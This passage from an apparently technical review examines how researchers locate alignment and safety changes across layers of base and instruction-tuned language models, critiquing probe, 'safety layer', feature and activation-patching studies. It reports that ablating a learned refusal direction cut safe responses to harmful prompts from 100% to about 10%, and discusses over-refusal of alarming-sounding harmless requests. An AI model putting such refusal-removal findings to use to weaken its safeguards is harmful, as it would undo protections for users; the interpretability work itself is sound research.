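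The developers solved the problem by initializing each marker's vector to the average of the vectors for the pieces of its name. For instance, the marker for reasoning started as the average of "th", "ink" and the other pieces. They then trained only the input embeddings and the output layer for 100 steps. A checkpoint saved after this training would be a good base model for a template comparison, since it would have adapted vectors for the markers while its other weights were still those from pretraining.

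Some base models have already trained on instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 100 billion tokens used in the mid-training of Olmo 3 Base include 5.0% from Flan, a collection of instruction tasks, and 1.1% from data used to fine-tune an earlier assistant. Such a model has already seen requests followed by answers, even if the chat template's markers are new to it. Comparing it with its tuned version leaves out what it learned from those examples, so the result will understate the total effect of instruction data.

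Results from the Qwen models show why a single test of the base model is not enough. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, and concludes that the model cannot process the chat markers. But the base versions of the older Qwen2.5 models scored written answers about as well with the template as without it. Although these are different models doing different tasks, a base model might predict reasonably well within a supplied answer and fail when it has to start one itself, right after the markers.

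### How much the template changes a measured difference

The Qwen2.5 results come from Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*. Li used 5,120 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and scored each response by its average log-probability per token. The margin is the difference between the two scores:

$$d_M = \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log Q_M(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log Q_M(y^- \mid x)$$

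where $Q_M$ is the probability under model $M$ and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. A positive margin means that the model finds the preferred response more probable per token. Li ran all eight models with plain prompts, then gave all of them the chat template. The table shows the mean margins.

| Parameters | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Base, template | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
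| 0.5 billion | 0.094 | 0.118 | 0.103 | 0.142 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| 3 billion | 0.165 | 0.267 | 0.185 | 0.501 |
| 7 billion | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.218 | 0.689 |

The tuned model had the larger margin at every size and in both formats, but in the two larger pairs the gap between base and tuned models was about three times as large with the template as without it. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the gap grew from 0.15 to 0.47. Almost all of this growth came from the tuned model, since the base model's margin rose by only 0.02.

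The four values also give the gap when each model gets its usual format, which is 0.49 at 7 billion parameters. We can divide this gap into 0.15 for training, measured in plain text, and 0.34 for adding the template to the tuned model, or into 0.47 for training, measured with the template, and 0.02 for adding the template to the base model. The template's share is 69% in the first calculation and 4% in the second. Both are valid because most of the gap comes from training and the template together, as the tuned model learned to respond to the template.

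In *The Convergence Gap*, the chat template added 0.632 nats. This increase measures the tuned model's response to the template, but without running the base model with the template too, we can't tell how much of that response was learned in tuning.

The template's effect was less consistent when Li counted only how often the preferred response scored higher. At 7 billion parameters, the tuned model's lead over the base model was 4.4 percentage points with plain prompts and 4.6 with the template. At 3 billion, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3 points. The templated results have no confidence intervals, and a few extreme responses can shift a mean margin a lot. But the plain-text intervals for the larger models are only about ±0.02 to 0.03, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the 0.32 change in the gap.

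Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM DNA* that format had a much smaller effect on a different task, detecting which models are related. They collected each model's answers to 600 prompts, turned the answers into vectors with a sentence-embedding model, and compressed the result into a short description of the model. A classifier then judged whether two models were related, for example because one was fine-tuned from the other. Base models always received the prompts as plain text, while tuned models received them either as plain text or in their chat template.

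With three sentence-embedding models, accuracy was 93.0%, 95.8% and 94.5% without the chat template, and 91.9%, 93.2% and 93.4% with it. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher without the template, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were around 5 points. A fifth of the 166 model pairs were set aside for testing, so each test pair accounted for about 3 points of accuracy. The three embedding models used the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

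Wu and colleagues conclude that plain text makes comparisons between base and tuned models fairer, which makes sense for tracing a model's ancestry. But if a tuned model answers more like its base model without the chat template, their relationship is easier to detect because the effects of tuning are harder to see. That would be a disadvantage for locating alignment changes.

### Instructions can change the layer at which a direction appears

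Neither Li nor Wu and colleagues measured hidden states. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured them in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, but they varied the instructions in the prompt, not the chat template. They studied four tuned models and no base models, so their experiment shows how wording can affect a layer curve, but not what training changed.

A linear probe was trained at every layer to separate true statements from false ones using the last token's hidden state. In one condition, the model read only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In the other, the question "Is the following correct?" came before the statement and "Answer:" came after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found in the two conditions were nearly at right angles. With instructions, the probes also succeeded at later layers on some tasks, most clearly for statements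 such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."

Adding "Answer:" also changed which token the probe read. Replacing its colon with a full stop made little difference, so the identity of the last token was not the main cause. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer", the probe again read the full stop at the end of the statement, and it found a direction close to the one found without any instruction. The effect therefore required reading the position after the answer cue.

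Prompts that kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence" also changed the direction, though less than a question about truth did. With these prompts, the probes performed about as well on other tasks as they did without instructions. Probes trained on arithmetic usually transferred better to simple facts when the prompt included a real question.

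A chat template also changes which token comes last, because it adds tokens after the user's text that lead into an answer. The last token may be a question mark in plain text, but with the template it is the end of the assistant header. If the peak moves to a later layer with the template, the cause could be the template's influence on the computation or just the change to a later token, which has to get its information about the request through attention. Measuring at the last token of the user's text in both runs would help separate these two causes.

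### Checking a reported shift of ten layers

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) report that instruction tuning moves a form of grammatical information about ten layers later. The task is to identify who will perform an action, which is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" but John in "John promised Mary to leave". They wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

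They trained probes to find the layers where hidden states revealed the right person. They then used activation patching to find where those states affected the answer, replacing the states at the two names and the verb with those from another sentence. They measured the effect as the share of wrong answers that patching corrected when the model had answered the other sentence correctly, minus the share it corrected when the model had not.

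The printed prompts are plain question-and-answer text with no chat template, and the method doesn't distinguish between base and tuned models. This suggests that both received the same format, so a difference in templates would not explain the shift. But the tuned models normally use a chat template, and its absence may have affected them. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered 41.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.2% for its base version. Without a run that uses the template, we can't tell whether tuning weakened the model's ability to answer these questions or plain text made that ability harder to use.

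Lu and colleagues measured the ten-layer gap within each tuned model, from its best probe layer to its best patching layer (16 to 26 for Qwen3-0.6B and 17 to 27 for Qwen3-14B), not between a base model and its tuned version. The patching experiment included both base and tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. For the "promised" sentences, that model's best patching layer was 18 to 20 in the base version and 26 in the tuned one, a shift of six to eight layers. The starting point of 16 is also uncertain, because the tuned version's best probe for those sentences was at layer 19.

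Each patching run began at the model's best probe layer and continued upwards. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the run started at layer 18, and the effect was highest there. The true peak could be in an earlier, untested layer, which would make the shift larger than eight layers. Each model was also tested on only 24 "promised" sentences.

The results support a later patching peak for one small tuned model in plain text, but they don't support a general shift of ten layers. Patching both versions of the model from the first layer upwards, once in plain text and once with the chat template, would show whether the later peak also occurs in the format the tuned model was trained to use.

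## Harmful and harmless prompts as probe inputs

To map safety across layers, researchers often run a tuned model on harmful and harmless requests, then look for the layers where the hidden states of the two sets differ. This method needs only the tuned model, so it works even when the developer hasn't released the base version, and it avoids the problem of giving the base model a template it has hardly seen. But the resulting map shows where the tuned model processes the two sets differently, which may not be where training changed it.

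Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic and wording, and they may differ in average length. These differences are in the text, so they are present whichever model reads it. A tuned model may also judge the harmful prompts to be harmful, and it usually refuses them. Only the judgement and the refusal are plausible results of safety training, and they can appear at different tokens, as the comparison of the last user-text token with the last template token showed.

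Length is the easiest of these differences to remove, because researchers can write pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. Wording is harder to control, because a request for something dangerous normally has to mention it.

### Safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024, later presented at ICLR) describes a small group of neighbouring layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The researchers took the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer of four tuned models. They compared the average cosine similarity of these hidden states for random pairs of harmless prompts and for random pairs with one harmless and one harmful prompt. They also converted the similarities to angles and plotted the difference between the two kinds of pair.

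In the first few layers, pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt were about as similar as pairs of two harmless prompts. In later layers, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs, and the gap grew quickly before levelling off. The researchers used the layers where the gap grew as a first estimate of the safety layers.

To find the exact borders of the safety layers, the researchers multiplied the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and counted how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refused. They then extended the range one layer at a time. If strengthening an extra layer increased refusals, they counted it as a safety layer. If refusals fell, they assumed the layer was diluting the effect.

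Baek's seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the final safety layer ranges as 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. The paper calls these the middle of the network, although the range in Llama-2-7b-chat is in the lower half of its 32 layers. The researchers also compared pairs of prompts in the base versions of the models, except for Phi-3, which has no public base version. They concluded that safety layers result from alignment and are not a general property of language models.

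That conclusion depends on what the gap measures. Scale every hidden state to length 1, and let $\mu_N$ and $\mu_H$ be the averages of the scaled states for harmless and harmful prompts at one layer. For randomly drawn pairs, the expected gap is

$$G = \mu_N \cdot \mu_N - \mu_N \cdot \mu_H = \mu_N \cdot (\mu_N - \mu_H)$$

The gap therefore depends on both how much the harmless prompts have in common and how far apart the two groups are. In an invented example, every state in a base model has a component of 0.9 that all prompts share and a second component of +0.1 for harmless prompts or −0.1 for harmful ones. The rest of each state is unique to its prompt and at right angles to the rest of every other state. Harmless pairs then have a similarity of 0.82 and mixed pairs 0.80, a gap that would be hard to see on a plot, but a linear probe that uses the second component classifies every prompt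 correctly. If tuning changes the components to 0.8 and ±0.4, the similarities become 0.80 and 0.48, which makes the gap obvious without changing the probe's accuracy.

A base model may therefore already separate harmful from harmless prompts even when it shows no gap between them. Comparing the base and tuned models is still the right approach. A gap that appears only after tuning is evidence that training changed something, but training may have amplified an existing difference.

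The token position where the gap is measured also matters. The last prompt token receives information about a harmful word only through attention, so the gap there may begin to grow at the layer where that information arrives.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on the same four tuned models. They compared the same 100 harmless questions with the original 100 harmful questions and then with nine new harmful sets. The gap appeared every time, with its phases at nearly the same layers. The result therefore does not depend on one harmful dataset, but it could still depend on some feature of the harmless questions, such as their style or length, because all ten comparisons used them.

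The exact borders were much less stable. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original refusal counts for all the models, and the original code for counting refusals was unavailable. They used GPT-4 to classify the answers, and its classifications closely matched a person's on a sample. The upper border at which refusals peaked varied with the set of alarming but harmless requests. For Llama 2, the peaks were at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, compared with the original border of 14. For Llama 3, they were at 13, 16 and 28, compared with 12. The missing code could explain why these results differ from the original ones, but not why they differ from each other, since Li and colleagues counted refusals the same way each time.

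*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also compares pairs of harmless prompts with pairs of one harmless and one malicious prompt. It argues that harmless requests with different meanings differ from each other far less than they differ from malicious ones, and it treats this gap as direct proof that safety layers exist. However, the harmless pairs come from one collection of prompts and the mixed pairs from two. Pairing cooking questions with tax questions might also produce a gap when compared with pairs of cooking questions. A second harmless collection, with its own topic and style, would show how large a gap to expect without any difference in harm.

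Baek reports that freezing the safety layers during later fine-tuning led to far fewer harmful answers than fine-tuning the whole model, with similar performance on the new task. This suggests that these layers help preserve refusals, but it does not show that alignment training changed them more than other layers.

### What it means when a base model separates the prompts

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's hidden state at every layer, in base and chat models from five families. The harmful prompts came from three published benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and exceeded 95% within a few more layers. The classifiers did about as well on the base models as on the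 chat models.

High probe accuracy in a tuned model's early layers is therefore not evidence that safety training changed those layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. A simpler possible explanation for the measurements is that benchmark writers and language models use different words and sentence patterns.

When every prompt ends with the same template token, the vectors at that token are identical before the first layer, so no classifier could do better than chance there. Zhou and colleagues cite their near-chance result at this stage as evidence that their classifiers were not overfitting, but identical vectors would produce that result whether or not the classifiers were prone to overfitting. In a related test, which also included jailbreak prompts and used each model's chat format, the linear classifier scored exactly 0.313 before the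 first layer in all ten models, as it would if the inputs were identical. In a measurement on the base model Llama-2-7B, the researchers ended every prompt with a newline to imitate the fixed ending of a chat template. This removes differences in the last token, but not in the words before it.

The rise to almost 80% after a single layer also suggests that classification depends heavily on vocabulary. Attention in the first layer can only collect information from the vectors of individual tokens, because no earlier layer has combined them. The last token's state at that point is closer to a weighted list of the prompt's words than to an interpretation of the request. A word like "bomb" could be enough to classify many prompts correctly.

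Maruyama and Pace, whose rewording test lowered probe scores near the start of Olmo 3's training, also tested prompts with more closely matched sentence structure. These came from existing benchmarks that pair each harmful prompt with a harmless version, which replaces the dangerous content but keeps the structure. On these prompts, the directions from the randomly initialized model scored between chance (0.5) and about 0.7. When the harmless versions were paraphrased so that their structure no longer matched, scores were high again early in training. Probes can therefore separate the two groups by sentence structure even when the content is carefully matched.

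A base model trained on a large part of the web probably represents something about harm, and scores on the matched prompts generally rose as pretraining continued. But accuracy on benchmark prompts doesn't measure how much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts comes from this knowledge. Harmless requests that contain alarming words, as in the four-group comparison of harm and refusal, are a better test.

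Separate labels for harm and refusal would also help. *LLM-VA* (2026) trains two classifiers at each layer, one for benign and toxic requests and one for requests that the model answers or refuses. It then gives each layer the score

$$\mathrm{Score}^{(l)} = C_a^{(l)}\,\mathrm{Acc}_a^{(l)} + C_b^{(l)}\,\mathrm{Acc}_b^{(l)}$$

where $a$ stands for answering, $b$ for benign, $\mathrm{Acc}$ is a classifier's accuracy, and $C$ measures how closely its direction matches the corresponding direction at the end of the network. The purpose is to choose layers to modify, for which a single total is practical. As a layer map, the total hides the distinction again, because a layer can rank highly through either classifier. Plotting the two terms separately would keep it visible.

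### Subtracting the base model's contrast

If a base model already separates harmful from harmless prompts, the natural correction is to subtract its contrast from the tuned model's. With $\bar h$ for the average hidden state over a set of prompts, at layer $l$ and token position $i$, the calculation is

$$\delta(l,i) = \left[\bar h^{(l,i)}_{\text{tuned, harmful}} - \bar h^{(l,i)}_{\text{tuned, harmless}}\right] - \left[\bar h^{(l,i)}_{\text{base, harmful}} - \bar h^{(l,i)}_{\text{base, harmless}}\right]$$

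Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Both models must receive the same prompts in the same format, and $i$ must refer to the same position throughout, such as the last token of the user's text.

The table applies the formula to invented scores. Each score is the average position of the hidden states along one fixed direction at a given layer.

| Layer | Base, harmful | Base, harmless | Tuned, harmful | Tuned, harmless | Base contrast | Tuned contrast | Difference-in-differences |
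|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The tuned model's contrast between harmful and harmless prompts peaks at layer 25. The average change from the base model to the tuned model is also largest there, at 1.75, compared with 1.25 at layer 15. The difference-in-differences, which measures how much the contrast changed between the models, peaks at layer 15. It is smaller at layer 25 because most of the tuned model's contrast there was already present in the base model, and most of the change between the models affected harmful and harmless prompts alike.

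The subtraction removes differences in topic, wording or length that affect both models equally. It also removes changes from training that are the same for every request, such as a general shift towards a chat style. It does not remove a stronger reaction to particular words. If training makes the model more sensitive to "kill" in any context, the result includes that increase, even though the word also appears in harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process?" Including such requests in the harmless set reduces this problem. The formula also does not separate a change in how the model judges harm from a change in whether it decides to refuse.

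The order of measuring length and subtracting matters when the direction of the contrast changes. Suppose the vector from harmless to harmful prompts has length 3 before and after tuning but turns by 60 degrees. Subtracting the lengths gives zero, while subtracting the vectors gives a difference of length 3. Comparing only the lengths could therefore miss a change like the sharp turn in Olmo 3's harmfulness direction at the start of instruction tuning.

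Even if training had no effect, random differences between small sets of prompts would make the length of $\delta$ greater than zero. One check is to assign the labels "harmful" and "harmless" at random and repeat the calculation many times. When Maruyama and Pace randomized the labels for their probes 20 times, the average score was 0.51, as expected, but single runs at later checkpoints could score far above or below chance, so one shuffled run would be a poor baseline.

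Probe accuracy is less suitable for this subtraction. If both models score 98% at a layer, the difference there is zero, even if training has moved the representations of harmful and harmless prompts much further apart.

### Features that respond to harmful prompts after tuning

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared harmful-harmless contrasts in a base model and its tuned version. They described the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each state from a few vectors, or features, chosen from a large dictionary. Unlike a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder learns from one model at a time, and they trained theirs on base models. The same features also described the tuned models' states well. On the same chat data, switching from the base to the tuned model added only about 2 to 3% to the variance that the features failed to explain.

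The researchers studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B at layer 15. In both the base and tuned models, they measured how much more active each feature was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Of the 64 features with the largest difference in each model, only 5 were shared. They conclude that tuning repurposes existing features by making them active on harmful requests.

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers combined each set of 64 into an approximation of the tuned model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the tuned model's features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the approximation built from the tuned model's features made the tuned model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with less than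 5% for the one built from the base model's features.

This is good evidence that features already available in the base model can control refusal after tuning. However, the comparison between the two sets of features is uneven. The refusal direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the tuned model, and the researchers chose the tuned model's features because they differed most between these two kinds of prompts. Those features were therefore likely to rebuild the direction better. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with it, compared with 0.34 for the base model's version.

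The small overlap of 5 features may also be partly due to the format, because Galichin and colleagues read the tuned model at the last token of its chat template and the base model at a newline after the instruction. Comparing two top-64 lists is also coarse, since a feature ranked 60th in one model and 70th in the other counts as not shared. Subtracting each feature's contrast in the base model from its contrast in the tuned model would avoid this cut-off. The refusal experiment selected features at a single layer, so it can't show where in the network the repurposing begins.

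The steering experiments by Maruyama and Pace are consistent with repurposing. Maruyama and Pace added harmfulness directions from different stages of training to the final Olmo 3 model. Directions from late pretraining changed its refusal rate modestly, while those from after instruction tuning changed it much more. However, later checkpoints are also more similar to the final model, so their directions should transfer better even without repurposing.

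### How far layer rankings agree across datasets

Some evidence suggests that the layers important for alignment depend little on the dataset. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (2024) identifies these layers by learning an on-or-off mask for the weight changes that alignment makes in each layer. The important layers overlapped by nearly 90% across substantially different alignment datasets. This much overlap would be unlikely if the choice of text could shift the important layers to anywhere in the network.

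The strength of this evidence depends on how many layers count as important. Two random selections of three quarters of the layers would have about three quarters of their layers in common, so a 90% overlap is much stronger evidence when a method selects only one tenth. The comparison also changes the alignment data, whereas a test of probe inputs would keep one tuned model and change only the text used to examine it. The result supports the claim that different kinds of alignment training rely on similar layers, but a harmful-harmless contrast could still identify other layers in the same model.

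Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, likewise found a pattern that exists before fine-tuning. They used CKA, without examples of the task, to find layers where a model's representations change markedly, and fine-tuning affected these same layers most. A model's structure after pretraining may therefore partly determine where later training changes it. This would explain why different datasets give similar rankings, and would mean the ranking is not specific to safety.

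At a finer scale, the choice of harmful prompts matters more. Li and colleagues ran each of three methods with ten harmful datasets. The methods select individual weights, rows and columns of weight matrices, or parts of a fine-tuning update. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of items selected with all ten datasets by the number selected with at least one. Most results fell between 0.28 and 0.72, but one was 0.01. After they removed the items that were also important for ordinary requests, no result was above 0.37.

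With ten sets, this measure can be low even when the sets share most of their members. If 80% of each set is common to all ten and the remaining 20% is unique to that set, the result is 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29, which is what one of the methods scored on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The source of the prompts still had a clear effect. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection. In one test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while the final addition, the dataset from the other source, lowered it by 23.7%. Both figures exclude items important for ordinary requests. A region can therefore seem stable across prompts from one collection but shrink when prompts from elsewhere are added.

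These results are compatible with the 90% agreement between layers, because two datasets can select different weights within the same layers. A broad range of layers can therefore be more reproducible than an exact set of weights. The re-run of the safety-layer study fits this pattern, since the layers where the gap grew were stable across ten harmful datasets, although the exact upper border varied.

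## Swapping hidden states layer by layer and region by region

Comparing hidden states shows where two models or two sets of prompts differ, but not which differences affect the answer. Activation patching can test which ones do. A patch "at layer 12" can mean replacing the states of every token at that layer or the state of a single token. The two procedures can give different layer-by-layer results for the same pair of models.

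### What a patch at one layer replaces

Suppose the base and tuned models read the same text, and a researcher replaces the base model's hidden states after layer $l$ with the tuned model's at every token. The base model's layers $l+1$ to $L$ then process only what the tuned model's layers 1 to $l$ computed. Researchers call this hybrid a stitched model, and Laubrock describes stitching as the special case of patching in which all positions are exchanged.

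Let $s(l)$ be the hybrid's score on some measure of behaviour when it is patched at layer $l$. This score reflects the changes in all layers up to $l$, not the contribution of layer $l$ alone. If training had changed only layer 5, the curve of $s(l)$ would stay at the base model's score through layer 4 and at the tuned model's score from layer 5 onward. A patch at layer 20 would have the full effect, although layer 20 is identical in the two models.

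The step $s(l) - s(l-1)$ is closer to a single layer's contribution. It is the effect of exchanging layer $l$ alone, with tuned layers below it and base layers above it. Patching from the base model into the tuned one puts base layers below layer $l$ and tuned layers above it, and exchanging the layer may then have a different effect.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured how much the effect of instruction-tuned upper layers depends on the lower layers, using five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth and tested all four combinations of base and tuned lower and upper layers. The score was the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token, at the first position where the two models disagreed. Replacing the base model's upper layers with tuned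 ones raised the score by 0.76 when the lower layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. The tuned upper layers therefore had more than three times the effect when they received hidden states from the lower layers they were trained with.

This dependence does not always appear. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the upper layers raised the score on mathematics prompts by 3.43 when given hidden states from the base model and by 3.28 when given states from the tuned model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also found almost no interaction between earlier and later layers. But its experiments patched at most eight tokens instead of all of them, and it studied training that came after supervised fine-tuning.

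Replacing the state of only one token leaves much more of the recipient model's own computation in place. Later tokens can still attend to unpatched states at every other position. Their own states also retain information from the token's original states in the layers below the patch. If a patch has no effect, the information may never have been in that state, may already have been copied to later tokens, or may also reach the answer by another route.

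The architecture determines the values at the ends of these curves, as it does in patching between prompts. The table shows how much of the difference between two models a patch can transfer, measured on the prediction that follows the last token.

| States replaced | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Only the effect of different input embeddings | Almost the whole difference |
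| One earlier token | Only the effect of that token's embedding | Nothing |
| The last token | Only the effect of that token's embedding | Almost the whole difference |

"Almost" is needed because the recipient keeps its own final normalisation and output table. When Laubrock tested hybrids at these two extremes, 15 of 16 scored within 0.05 of the model they were expected to match.

Patching all tokens is useful only between models. Within the same model, copying every token's state from one prompt's run into another's reproduces the first run, whichever layer is patched. This is why *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patches the residual stream at a single token.

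Even a single-token curve can be a poor guide to which layers produce an effect. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), patching the residual stream seemed to switch the model's intent after layer 16, but it could not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought in the information about intent.

### Several layer maps from one pair of models

Laubrock's experiments on human and AI texts show how much the maps can differ. Laubrock used German textbook summaries to compare the base OLMo 2 7B model with its supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. The score is the sensitivity $d'$, which is 0 at chance and negative when a model rates the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. It was −0.12 for the base model and −0.50 for the tuned one. Laubrock then inserted the tuned model's hidden states into the base model, one layer and one part of the prompt at a time.

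| States taken from the tuned model | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|
| All tokens | Nearly the whole change at layer 6 ($d'$ = −0.48) |
| The instruction before the text | 34 to 48% of the change at layers 6 to 10 |
| The text | No transfer at any layer tested |
| The question and answer cue after the text | The whole change at layer 12 ($d'$ = −0.50) |

For the same two models and the same prompts, a study that patched all tokens could place the change in the first six layers, one that patched only the question and answer cue would place it around layer 12, and one that patched only the text would find no change.

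Below layer 12, the change is spread over several parts of the prompt, and by layer 12 it is entirely in the tokens after the text. But the effect of patching all tokens varied across layers, and at layer 8 it transferred only part of the change.

Some hybrids also scored outside the range of the two original models. For Apertus, $d'$ was 0.43 in the base model and −0.04 in the tuned one. It was 0.73 with only the first layer taken from the tuned model, and −0.50 with the first eight. A peak or dip in a cut-point curve can therefore come from joining mismatched parts of the two models.

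As a control, Laubrock stitched the same models on a factual task that training had hardly changed, and the hybrids stayed close to the original models. Laubrock notes that this control is incomplete because the factual scores were far from chance. When scores are near chance, small disturbances can change how a model ranks the texts.

The choice of tokens can matter just as much at a single layer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) added learned prefixes that changed a model's answers to logic problems, then restored hidden states from the run without the prefix. At layer 35 of 40, restoring the states at all the original prompt tokens removed 80% of the change in the answer score. Restoring only the state at the answer token removed 5%, and restoring only the states at the logic problem's tokens removed none. The experiment used one model and 36 cases, with no base model for comparison.

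### A claim that alignment sits in the middle layers

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used patching to look for the layers where preference training acts. The study compared Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless–Honest data. In each pair, human annotators had chosen one response, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The score for a prompt $x$ was the difference in log-probability:

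$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury inserted the tuned model's hidden states into the base model one layer at a time. Patching the middle of the 16 layers raised the score most, while patching early or late layers had little effect. Patching from the base model into the tuned one, or replacing the states with random noise, changed the score very little. At layer 9, reconstructing the tuned states from only four directions had about the same mean effect as using the full states (161.6 compared with 160.3). Chaudhury concludes that alignment is localized in the middle layers and needs only a few directions.

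The weak effect of late patches is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Chaudhury does not specify which tokens were patched. If all of them were, a patch after the last layer should have given the base model almost exactly the tuned model's score. A small effect there would mean that the two models scored the pairs similarly, so the peak in the middle layers would be a property of the patched model that neither original model has. If only some tokens were patched, the curve depends on which tokens they were.

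The score also sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so it depends on length. If a patch lowered every token's log-probability by 1 nat, and the rejected response was 20 tokens longer than the preferred one, the score would rise by 20 without any change in preference. Li's comparison of the Qwen2.5 models avoided this problem by dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. The weak effect of random noise suggests that disruption alone does not explain the peak, but per-token scores would test this more directly.

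Splitting the score by token position could move the peak to a different layer. In a made-up example, patching layer 8 raises the log-probability of each of the first five tokens of a preferred response by 1 nat and each of the other 95 by 0.2 nats. Patching layer 12 raises each of the first five by 4 nats and leaves the rest unchanged. Layer 8 has the higher total, 24 nats to 20, but patching layer 12 has four times the effect on the first five tokens, where a model usually commits to helping or refusing. Chaudhury's data may not follow this pattern, but a summed score cannot rule it out.

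Chaudhury also fitted a LASSO regression, a method that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' final-token states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, meaning that pairs with a larger distance at that layer had a smaller predicted gain. Distances at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together because each layer adds to the previous hidden state. LASSO often keeps one of several correlated predictors and drops the rest, so this result is only weak evidence that layer 8 is more important than its neighbours.

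It is also unclear whether the final token used in the regression is the last token of the response or of the prompt. The hidden state at the last response token cannot affect the score, because it predicts only what would come after the response. The hidden state at the last prompt token directly predicts only the first token of the response.

In another test, swapping in states recorded while the tuned model read preferred responses raised the score, and swapping in states recorded on rejected responses lowered it. Chaudhury interprets this as a directed reward signal. But the pattern could appear without any preference training if the same states were in place when the model scored both responses, because states recorded on a response help predict that response's next words.

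*Alignment Is Localized* shows that some middle-layer patches strongly affect a summed score in one small model, but it does not establish that preference training made its changes in those layers.

### The template region in tuned models

Leong and colleagues divided the prompt into regions to find where tuned models get the information they use to refuse. They studied six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length. Because the models split text into tokens differently, they prepared a separate set of pairs for each model.

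Matching the lengths prevents a longer request from drawing more attention just by having more tokens. This could otherwise happen because, at each attention head, the weights that a token gives to itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. Equal lengths also allow each token in one request to be paired with a token in the other. The requests still differed in topic and wording, since the harmful ones came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset.

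For each attention head, the researchers added up the attention from the last prompt token to a region $R$, either the user's text or the template after it. They then calculated how this total differed between harmful and harmless requests:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

Across the models, some heads shifted attention strongly from the user's text to the template when the request was harmful. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average share of attention fell by 0.05 for the user's text and rose by 0.045 for the template. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the share for the user's text fell by 0.178, but only 0.025 of this went to the template, while 0.150 went to the first token. Leong and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, where heads attend to the first token when they have little to contribute. A map that combined all template tokens, before and after the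 request, would hide this difference between the models.

Attention weights alone do not show what the model uses, so the researchers also replaced what attention heads read from one region during a harmful request with the corresponding information from the harmless request. They left the last token's own state unchanged and measured the effect with a linear probe that separates harmful from harmless requests in the final hidden state. Changing a few heads in the template region moved the result strongly towards compliance. Changing heads in the user-text region had much less effect, and in most models a gap remained even after many more heads were changed.

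Replacing what the last token reads directly from the user's text has only a small effect. This suggests that most of the relevant information about the request reaches the last token through the template tokens, which have already taken it from the user's text and are not changed by the replacement. The small effect therefore does not mean that the request is unimportant.

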